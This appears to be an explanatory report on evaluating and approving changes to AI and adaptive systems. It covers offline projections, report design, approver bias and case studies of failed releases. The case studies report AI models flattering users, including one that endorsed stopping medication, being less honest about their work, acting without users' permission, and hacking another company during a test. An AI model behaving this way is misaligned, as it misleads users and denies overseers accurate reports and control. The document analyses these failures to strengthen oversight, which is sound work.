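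A policy learned from a larger log can perform worse in practice. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) tested two offline-trained policies in a classroom. One was trained on a small set of expert demonstrations and stepped in only when its choice differed from the student's. The other was trained on a much larger set of past records. Students with the first policy did significantly better on the final test, after adjustment for initial scores.

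The systems differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which condition matters most. CK-12 had more data, fewer options, larger effects and a weaker standard of comparison than Criteo, and any of these could explain why its projection looks more accurate.

### The failures that nobody publishes

Published studies probably make offline projections look better than they are, because a team whose projected improvement fails in service has less reason to publish. Suppose 100 teams each run a live test of a projected improvement, and 30 of the changes work. If teams publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will see 24 successes and 14 failures, which is a success rate of 63% instead of the true 30%.

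Comparing a whole series of past tests, as Gilotte and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but they do not explain how the 39 tests in their dataset were selected. Registering projections before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, also makes it harder to drop a failed forecast.

Neither practice reveals the good changes that an offline test wrongly rejected, because rejected changes usually don't reach users. Disney's two proposed fixes for genre mismatch failed offline, for example, so there is no live result to compare with the offline one. An operator could measure such errors by running small live trials of a few harmless rejected changes, chosen at random so that staff don't pick their favourites. If one in five helped, the operator would know that its offline test was too strict.

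## What should the people who approve a change be shown?

Approvers rarely have time to study the log or read thousands of simulated replies, so they decide from the projected-impact report. Because offline projections can be badly wrong, staff need to include the evidence behind each figure.

### What the report should contain

| Item | Why approvers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact difference between versions | A summary can leave out an edit, or describe a version that is no longer live |
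| The expected effect, with its interval | A projected gain of 6 points might really be 1 or 11 |
| The share of cases that would change | A small average gain can come from a few changed responses or from thousands |
| Effects by group | A gain for most customers can hide a loss for some |
| Guardrail metrics | The main measure can improve while costs or complaints rise |
| Worst cases | An average does not show how serious each failure is |
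| How much of the log supports the estimate | A large log may hold few records of what the candidate would do |
| Untested assumptions | The interval covers only sampling error |
| The rollback plan | Some effects remain after the old version returns |

Staff can show approvers the old and new text of a rule or prompt side by side. For a retrained model, staff can identify the two versions and the training data, but approvers will learn more from examples where the versions respond differently.

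Where possible, approvers should see the share of cases that would improve separately from the share that would get worse. A net gain of 2 points could mean that 2% of cases improve and none get worse, or that 12% improve and 10% get worse. For example, the threshold proposed for the credit pipeline looked excellent until someone counted the correct decisions it would have turned into errors.

Staff can make this split when they replay both versions on the same cases and grade every response. Logged outcomes alone aren't enough, because each customer received only one response and nobody knows how the other would have worked. For example, staff can tell from the voucher log that calm customers would do better on average, but not how many individuals would do worse.

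Staff should choose the groups before they see the results. If a change has no effect on any of 20 groups, and the estimates are independent, there is still a 40% chance ($1-0.975^{20}$) that at least one group shows a loss large enough for its 95% interval to exclude zero. If approvers see only the groups that staff picked afterwards, they can't tell a real problem from a loss that appeared by chance.

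### A 47.7% gain that was not ready to launch

Advertising exchanges auction space on a web page while the page loads. The reserve price, or floor, is the lowest payment the seller will accept. A higher floor makes some buyers pay more, but the seller loses the sale if no bid reaches it. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) used public auction logs from the advertising company iPinYou to compare 18 ways of raising floors with the floors in force at the time.

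The best candidate looks at the gap between the bid and the existing floor. If the gap is at least 100 price units, it raises the floor to the 75th percentile of existing floors, unless the floor is already higher. Otherwise it changes nothing. Shekhar and Howard estimated revenue by replaying each auction with the same bids:

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\,\mathbf{1}\{b_i \ge f_i^{\pi}\}\,\max(p_i, f_i^{\pi}),$$

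where $D_i$ is 1 if the space originally sold, $b_i$ is the bid, $p_i$ the original payment and $f_i^{\pi}$ the new floor. If a buyer bid 250 and paid 60, and the new floor is 80, the replay records a payment of 80. The candidate did well on three estimates:

| Evidence | Projected gain in revenue per auction |
|---|---|
| Replay of 53.3 million auctions over seven days | 47.7% |
| Conservative doubly robust estimate (10th percentile of resampled results) | 45.8% |
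| Replay of 10.6 million later auctions, with the rule unchanged | 43.9% |

In the later period, the projected gain was positive on all nine days. The candidate also passed seven guardrails, including limits on lost sales, clicks and purchases. Buyers' reactions would have to cut the new revenue by $1 - 1/1.477 = 32.3\%$ to cancel the gain.

But all three estimates assume that buyers keep bidding as before, so their agreement is no evidence of how buyers would react. The public logs also contain no propensities for the candidate floors, and the conservative estimate uses simulated ones. The guardrails were a weak test too. Of the 18 candidates, 16 passed all seven guardrails, and the other two failed only because they raised revenue by less than 0.5%. The best candidate kept every recorded sale in the later data, but this result largely follows from its design, because it raises the floor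 after receiving the bid. Buyers who noticed that a high bid raised their own price would have a reason to bid less.

Shekhar and Howard therefore give each candidate one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The estimate and its lower bound are strong, the propensities are credible, the guardrails pass, and no doubt remains about reactions or interference | Release with monitoring |
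| Validate online | The offline evidence is strong, but propensities, reactions or interference remain unknown | Shadow mode, then a controlled live test |
| Hold | The evidence is mixed, support is unstable or a guardrail is in doubt | Better evidence before any live test |
| Redesign | Support is weak, a group would suffer or an important outcome was not measured | A new candidate, log or measure |

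Seven yes-or-no checks determine the verdict: a gain in replay, a gain on later data, adequate support, a positive lower bound, the guardrails, tolerance of adverse reactions, and live evidence on interference. Shekhar and Howard score each check as 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so one failure rules out a launch however large the gain, which is not the case with Meituan's combined score. The floor candidate passed the first six checks but had no live evidence on interference, so its verdict was "validate online".

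They compared this procedure with five simpler rules, which ranked the candidates by replay, replay with guardrails, the average doubly robust estimate, the conservative doubly robust estimate, or replay on later data. All five picked the same candidate, and Shekhar and Howard count each pick as a recommendation to launch. That is partly a matter of definition, because a rule that only ranks candidates doesn't include the option of a live test. Their own procedure can't return "launch" until someone has run a live test, so "validate online" is the best verdict an untested candidate can get. The procedure's main benefit is that approvers have to consider separately which candidate is best and whether it is ready.

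The study reanalyses logs from 2014 or earlier, and Shekhar and Howard never ran the live test they propose, which is 7 to 14 days in shadow mode followed by 14 to 28 days of alternating hourly between the old and new floors on each exchange. Until someone runs that test, it is unknown whether the gain is real or whether an immediate launch would have done harm.

Two details of the procedure are poor models for a report. If no later data exist, the software marks the check on later data as passed and notes that the evidence is missing. A separate "not tested" entry would serve approvers better. The procedure also counts the recommendation not to launch the candidate directly as one of the five "robustness checks" that the candidate passed.

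### Choosing which cases to show

Approvers also need to see how the new version behaves, and the choice of examples can change their decision. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with a game in which an agent moves around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and each step. Participants watched it play one board and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections.

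Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. In each of five rounds, they got one of four kinds of information:

- a notice that the agent had changed, with no demonstration and no choice;
- the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected;
- the two policies side by side on a random board;
- the two policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

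Those who saw a demonstration could accept or reject the update. Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. The most useful comparison is between people who saw the corrected board and those who saw the board with the largest difference:

| Share of correct choices | Same board | Most different board |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
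| Harmful updates, judged across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

Seeing the corrected board helped people recognise that the agent had improved there. But they accepted more than half of the updates that made the agent worse overall, which is worse than chance. Their satisfaction with the demonstrations did not reflect this. The average score was 4.98 for the corrected board and 4.90 for the most different one, and the difference was not statistically significant. An operator therefore can't judge a report format by asking approvers whether they like it.

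The exact figures are unlikely to apply to professional staff. The participants were not experts, the task was simple, and they were judging updates based on their own corrections, which may have made them more eager to see an improvement than an independent approver. More importantly, the software used the scoring rule that defined success to find the most different board. An operator can find conversations where two support agents respond differently, but has no perfect score to show which response is better.

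A single striking case can also mislead. If a candidate does slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one, approvers who see only the board where the versions differ most will miss the 17 improvements. They should therefore see the case that prompted the change, to check whether it fixes the original problem; the cases where the versions differ most, to see where it could do damage; and a random sample of changed cases, to see what is typical.

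Staff can also pick out the past records that most affect the estimate. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define the influence of record $j$ as

$$I_j = \hat V_{-j} - \hat V,$$

the change in the estimate when that record is removed. They tried this on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using 346 patient histories to evaluate a treatment policy. Six treatment steps each had an influence of more than 5% of the estimate, and an intensive-care doctor reviewed them.

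One step had an influence of 29%. It contained a single very low blood pressure reading, after which the patient received no treatment. The patient was alert and the readings before and after were stable, so the doctor concluded that it was a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another step, treatment seemed to come too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After Gottesman and colleagues corrected the two records, neither had a large influence. If an influential record leads to a situation where the log has nothing similar to the candidate policy's next action, they recommend declaring, without asking an expert, that the policy cannot be evaluated.

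In the voucher log, the most influential records are those of the six calm customers who received a voucher and remained dissatisfied. Removing any one of these records raises the self-normalised estimate by about 0.75 points. If one of the six complaints was in fact resolved, correcting its record raises the estimate by a full point. Staff can read all six conversations in a few minutes. They should also check some of the 54 successes, because looking for errors only among the failures would bias the estimate upwards.

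### How presentation affects decisions

There is little evidence on how people who approve changes to adaptive systems read these reports. The closest evidence is about public officials, who also decide whether to adopt something based on a summary of its projected effects.

Effect size can crowd out the quality of the evidence. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 US local-government staff to choose between invented programmes whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each difference raised the chance of a recommendation:

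| Difference between programmes | Increase |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Political support instead of opposition | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| A statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| A sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

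Participants also rated programmes with large effects as better tested, although the evidence was otherwise the same. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, so the sample may not be typical. Still, this suggests that approvers who see a large gain at the top of the page may discount warnings further down. The figures on support should therefore appear next to the gain.

Programmes with large effects were also over 10 points more likely to be recommended when the effect appeared as a percentage change than as percentage points. In the projected voucher result, resolved complaints would rise from 67.8% to 74.0%, which staff could describe as a gain of 6.2 points, 9% more resolved complaints or 19% fewer unresolved ones. The result is harder to exaggerate when it is given as 62 more complaints resolved in every 1,000.

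Without an interval, approvers can't tell whether two policies really differ, which is why *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) treats a single number as of little use on its own. But showing an interval doesn't ensure that people use it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked officials, aid staff and researchers to estimate a programme's effect before and after seeing new results. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals.

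Vivalt and Coville compared them with an ideal reader, who moves from a prior estimate $\mu$ towards a new result $Y$ by the fraction

$$k = \frac{v_0^2}{v_0^2 + v^2},$$

where $v_0$ is the reader's prior uncertainty and $v$ the standard error of the result. Suppose an approver expects the voucher change to have no effect, give or take 3 points. The gain of 6.2 points has a standard error of about 2.6 with self-normalised weights, so the approver should now expect 3.5 points. With plain weights the standard error is about 6.9, and the same gain should lead the approver to expect only 1 point. An approver who ignores the interval would react equally to both.

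People in the study responded better to sample sizes than to equivalent intervals, which is a good reason to give the effective sample size, in words such as "about as informative as 154 complaints from a live trial". Giving the raw size of the log, 1,000 complaints, would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some officials do take sample size into account. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian mayors valued studies with larger samples more highly.

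Comparison with an alternative helps people judge the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, a 10% larger impact raised the value that US policymakers placed on a programme by only about 3.3%. The increase was about 5.3% when they had either a side-by-side comparison or a calculator that combined several measures into one. OES, a US government evaluation office, reports that participants assessed programmes with and without these aids in random order. The side-by-side comparison is the safer choice for a projected-impact report, because a combined score can hide a loss on one measure.

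A recommendation can also influence approvers separately from the evidence. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that officials would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller estimated effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended it. This is not necessarily a mistake, since local experts may know things that a study missed. But approvers should be told who is recommending a change and whether that person also designed it.

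### An example report

The report below is for the proposal to give a voucher to every customer whose order is late. Each voucher costs €5. The report uses the self-normalised estimate from the voucher log. The guardrail limit, the replay example and the release details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | A live trial on 5% of complaints for two weeks, recommended by the support analyst who designed the change. Verdict: validate online. |
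| Exact change | Version 8 gives vouchers at random to 80% of angry customers and 10% of calm ones. The candidate gives one to everybody. Nothing else changes. |
| Expected effect | 740 of every 1,000 complaints resolved instead of 678. That is 62 more, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 110. |
| Support in the log | About as informative as 154 complaints from a live trial. Sixty calm customers carry 60% of the weight. Staff tested no other candidate on this log. |
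| Responses that change | 620 of every 1,000, all from an apology to a voucher (80 angry customers, 540 calm). |
| Effects by group | Angry: 48% to 50% resolved (gain of −0.4 to 4.4 points). Calm: 81% to 90% (gain of 1.5 to 16.5 points). |
| Cost | Rises from €1,900 to €5,000 per 1,000 complaints, or €50 for each extra complaint resolved. |
| Guardrail | Repeat complaints within seven days must not rise by more than 3 points. Not tested: the log does not link complaints by the same customer. |
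| Worst cases | In a replay, one customer with four complaints in a month would have received four vouchers. Conversation attached, with the six failures among calm customers. |
| Untested assumptions | Customers will not complain more often to get vouchers. The log records mood correctly. Future complaints will resemble these. |
| Alternative | Vouchers for all angry customers, with no change for calm ones: 8 more resolved per 1,000, for 80 more vouchers. |
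| Rollback | The support manager can restore version 8 within five minutes. Vouchers already issued stay valid. |

The approver still has to decide whether an extra resolved complaint is worth €50, which is a value judgement. If the agent handles 1,000 complaints a day, the two-week trial would cover about 700 complaints and cost roughly €2,170 in extra vouchers. It would measure the gain to within about 3.3 points, enough to confirm an improvement of 6 points but not one of 2. Two weeks is probably too short to find out whether customers learn to complain for vouchers, so that assumption would still be untested when anyone later requested a full release.

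## Does human approval stop harmful changes?

Human approval stops some harmful changes, but operators rarely publish how many get past it. It can fail when the evidence does not show the harm, when approvers overrule a warning, or when somebody releases a change without asking them. AI companies have described examples of each.

### GPT-4o: good numbers and an uneasy feeling

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user reported that it had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

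OpenAI's review combined offline tests, hands-on testing by staff, safety tests and a live comparison on a small number of users. The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the live comparison seemed to like the new version. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and discouraged sycophancy in its written principles for the model, but none of its release tests measured it. The company chose to rely on the test results over the testers' unease and launched the new version.

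The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

The live comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed because it judged the update by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings that the update had added to the model's training signals. A model trained on such ratings will probably score well on them whether or not it has become more useful. The testers were judging something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than such a small group would normally get.

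OpenAI has since promised to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the live results are good. This gives testers more power but will also hold back some good updates. The company does not report how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how reliable their unease is. Georgetown Law says OpenAI has not disclosed who authorised the release or what results the update had to achieve, and has not arranged independent checks of its fixes.

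### Claude Code: many reviews with the same gap

A year later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated complaints that its coding agent Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three approved changes in 2026:

| Change | Evidence before release | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April |
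| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, to cut costs | Passed code reviews and tests | 26 March to 10 April |
| A prompt instruction to write less | No loss of quality in several weeks of tests | 16 to 20 April |

Staff knew about the loss of quality before the first change, but wrongly thought users would accept it in return for speed. More tests would not have corrected this mistake, because it was about what users wanted.

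The second change contained a bug. The software was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug got through several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

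So many checks can miss the same bug if they share a gap. Suppose a share $s$ of bad changes is invisible to every check, and each of $n$ checks independently catches a share $c$ of the others. The share of bad changes that gets through is

$$s + (1-s)(1-c)^n.$$

With five checks that each catch 70%, only 0.2% of harmful changes get through if $s$ is zero. If $s$ is 20%, 20.2% get through, and a sixth check of the same kind would barely lower that figure. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns would have been more likely to find this bug. Even that test could have missed it, because an unrelated display change was hiding the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff took more than a week to find the cause.

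Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests both missing context and the reviewer's ability matter. But one bug is little evidence of how often Opus 4.7 would find others, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the model raises.

The third change limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. It did not lower scores on the tests staff had chosen. After the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With many tests, one may drop by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. But the same drop in two models is less likely to be noise. Anthropic now runs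 a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

If an approver saw "no regressions" before that release, the summary was accurate but based on too few tests. A projected-impact report should therefore list what the tests covered as well as what they found.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports the reasons Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave in an interview. The new model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without users' permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

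Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had tests for the faults that mattered, compared the results with the version in service, and treated a decline as a reason to stop. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that always stays within its instructions may give up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", and this could have hidden the decline if OpenAI had averaged these measures into a single score, as Meituan does with its two measures.

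The timing may have contributed to the decision. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. The same process might not stop a similar model in a year without such an incident. No one can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release, so how much harm the decision prevented is unknown.

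Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the successor, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. These accounts give no scores or thresholds that would show which.

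### A change that avoided review

On 14 May 2025 somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", but did not explain how. The company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

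The release software has to block any version without a recorded approval, because a written rule that prompts need review does not prevent the release of unreviewed ones. The person who proposes a change must not be able to switch that check off. Emergency changes also need a route, but it can require a second person and leave a record.

After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public access to Grok's prompts. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a strange instruction if the published prompt is the one in use, but it comes too late to replace approval. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), on Senator Hickenlooper's website, US lawmakers asked in July which checks xAI had introduced.

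### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

These cases can't show how often approval works, because companies explain failures that users have noticed, while most changes that approvers refuse never become public. Experiments can measure how often people catch errors, but they mostly test single decisions rather than changes to a policy.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises several older findings. In a 1999 flight-simulator study, participants followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky at first changed their decisions to fit a risk-scoring tool, then gradually returned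 to their old habits. An operator that checks its approvers only in the first month could therefore misjudge how they will behave later.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully.

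That is encouraging for operators whose approvers know the system and are accountable for the result. But expertise doesn't help if the report omits the problem, and an approver under pressure to release may have little more incentive to check than an online worker.

Extra research doesn't always help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In one, participants searched online to check the answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, seeing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but the method gave no overall advantage. An operator could try something similar by asking a staff member to write the case against each proposed change.

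The grid game described earlier is the closest experiment to approving a policy change. People caught far more harmful updates when the software selected more revealing examples, so some apparent bias may come from the material approvers receive.

### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them. Research on individual decisions has a similar problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI. But it is sensible to agree with good advice, so agreement should be checked against the correct answers.

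Suppose 10% of proposals are bad. Careful approvers reject half of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. Careless approvers reject 9.5% of all proposals at random. Both groups approve 90.5%:

| | Careful approvers | Careless approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals approved, per 1,000 | 50 | 90.5 |
| Good proposals approved, per 1,000 | 855 | 814.5 |
| Share of approved changes that are bad | 5.5% | 10% |

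The careless group does not affect the quality of deployed changes. An operator could tell the two groups apart only if it knew which proposals were bad.

Operators can test whether human approval stops harmful changes by seeding the approval queue with proposals that staff know to be harmful. Approvers should know that this happens but not which proposals are seeded, and the release software must block those proposals even if somebody approves them. Past incidents are a good source of seeded proposals, which could copy the credit pipeline's threshold or Claude Code's limit on length.

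It takes a fair number of planted faults to estimate approvers' catch rate usefully. If they catch 7 out of 10, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If they catch 28 out of 40, the range narrows to about 54% to 83%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that staff thought to include, so it probably overstates how many unfamiliar faults the approvers would catch.

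*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, recommends this general approach. It treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

### Fatigue

Most research on approval fatigue concerns people who approve an agent's individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, it might show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not the script's contents. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong,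 so they can't show how often review works.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

If staff approved the last 50 changes without reading them, their record is no evidence that the next 50 are safe. For operators deciding when to hand approval over to software, seeded changes and measured outcomes are a much better basis than the number of changes people have approved.

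Approvers are unlikely to tire if an operator releases one change a month, but fatigue is a greater risk when proposals arrive every night, as they did for AllPath's operator, especially if most are trivial.

### Does a human signature make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that weak oversight can also do harm. He surveyed some 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then gives false reassurance, makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify their use of an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption.

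Hindi's argument (2025, in *Green*) applies only partly to approving policy changes. He points out that overseers often have many cases to review on tight schedules. But someone who approves a new refund rule can spend a day on that one decision and look for patterns that a person handling one refund at a time may never notice.

If a report omits a risk and an approver signs it, the operator can blame the approver for a fault that nobody could have found in the report. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. With that record, investigators could examine the people who prepared the evidence for a bad release as well as the person who signed.

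### What surveys of software teams found

Many companies require a manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team, to approve software releases. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) compared such arrangements using several years of surveys of software professionals. Teams that needed outside approval released less often, took longer to deliver a change and recovered more slowly from failures, and their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work, or that had no approval process at all, performed better overall.

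Forsgren and colleagues conclude that outside approval does not make systems more stable. One plausible reason is that outside reviewers know less about a change than the people who built it. Waiting for approval can also lead teams to save up changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace.

But the surveys show a correlation between approval boards and performance, and companies were not randomly assigned to have boards. Suppose that at companies with complicated systems, 30% of releases fail without a board and 20% fail with one, while at companies with simple systems, 20% fail without a board. If only the companies with complicated systems use boards, a survey will find the same failure rate in both groups, although the boards have prevented a third of the failures at the companies that use them. A company may also set up a board because it has had many failures.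 The survey answers came from the teams, who may dislike outside approval and remember its delays better than the faults it caught.

The surveys also measured a different outcome, counting changes that impaired a service or needed an urgent fix. A team could easily leave out a change that made a chatbot flatter its users, because the chatbot would keep running normally. The findings are a good reason to doubt that a distant committee will catch technical faults, but they are much weaker evidence on whether someone outside the team should judge a change that might harm users.

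### What gives approval force

The most basic requirement is that approvers can refuse a change, on grounds agreed before anyone sees the results. For the voucher trial, the operator could decide in advance that breaching the limit on repeat complaints blocks a wider release. The approver then doesn't have to argue for a delay against colleagues who are pleased with the main result. For faults that nobody can measure yet, the operator can let a named tester hold a release until somebody investigates the concern. A two-day hold would have done OpenAI little harm in April 2025, although it might not have been long enough to identify sycophancy.

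Approvers should be independent of the person who proposed the change, and their pay and targets should not depend on its release. But they need to understand the system, and the survey evidence favours a colleague from a neighbouring team over a committee that meets once a month. For changes that affect vulnerable people, the operator can add an approver who knows those people, such as a teacher for the tutoring system.

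Reviewers need time and a way to improve a proposal without rejecting it outright. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let users approve, edit or reject an agent's actions. The same options suit policy changes, but an edited change is a new candidate and has to be tested again.

A record of past forecasts helps approvers judge the latest one. Suppose the gains predicted in the same staff's last ten projections averaged 5 points, but the actual gains averaged 2. Scaling the voucher projection of 6.2 points by the same ratio would give a gain of about 2.5. Ten past changes allow only a rough correction, but approvers can see from them whether staff are habitually optimistic, which they couldn't tell from a single report.

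The evidence for these conditions comes from a few public failures and from research into similar tasks. None of it comes from an experiment that gave the conditions to some approval teams and withheld them from others. Operators with many releases could test some of the conditions, for instance by giving approvers more time for a random half of the seeded changes.

### Automating the routine approvals

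Staff with limited attention may catch more harmful changes by reviewing fewer changes overall. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts agents' actions by whether someone could undo them and how much damage a mistake would cause. The software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. An operator could sort policy changes the same way, so that a spelling correction goes through automatically while a higher refund limit always needs approval.

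The benefit depends on how well the software sorts. Suppose 40 proposals arrive each week, four of them are bad, and the approver has two hours. With three minutes for each proposal, the approver catches 30% of the bad ones, and 2.8 a week get through. Now let software approve 30 proposals, which leaves 12 minutes for each of the other ten, and suppose the approver then catches 70%. These are invented figures:

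| Bad proposals that the software approves | Bad proposals that get past the approver | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

If the software wrongly approves three of the four, it does worse than hurried human review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had allowed. It also cites a finding, from a review of existing systems, that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

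The best-known plan of this kind is from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks in new features and updates. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with any conditions to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complex issues, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

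Former employees objected that launches would become faster and face less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, formerly Meta's director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises. The team that wants to launch also answers the questionnaire, so the review loses some independence as well as human attention. NPR's report was published before there were any results, so it can't show whether the automated assessments missed more risks than the human ones.

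Reviewers would do better to sort changes by which actions they can affect and how many people will encounter them before anyone notices a fault. Sorting them by apparent size would be a mistake. The instruction that made Claude Code worse was two sentences long, easy to reverse and seemed to affect only style. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

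Staff can check the sorting by reviewing a random sample of the changes that software approved. If they examine 50 and find none harmful, up to about 6% of the automatically approved changes could still be harmful. An operator that needs more assurance has to review a larger sample or have people decide on more of the changes.

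## How is an approved change released, checked and undone?

The damage a faulty version does depends largely on how many people get it before someone stops it. In the earlier example, a bad change lowers the success rate by 3 points on a system with 10,000 interactions a day, and staff take eight days to notice. If everybody has the new version, it causes 2,400 extra failures. If 5% of users have it, it causes 120. If the approver signs off only on the version, whoever runs the release decides how many users are exposed to it.

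### A release plan for the voucher rule

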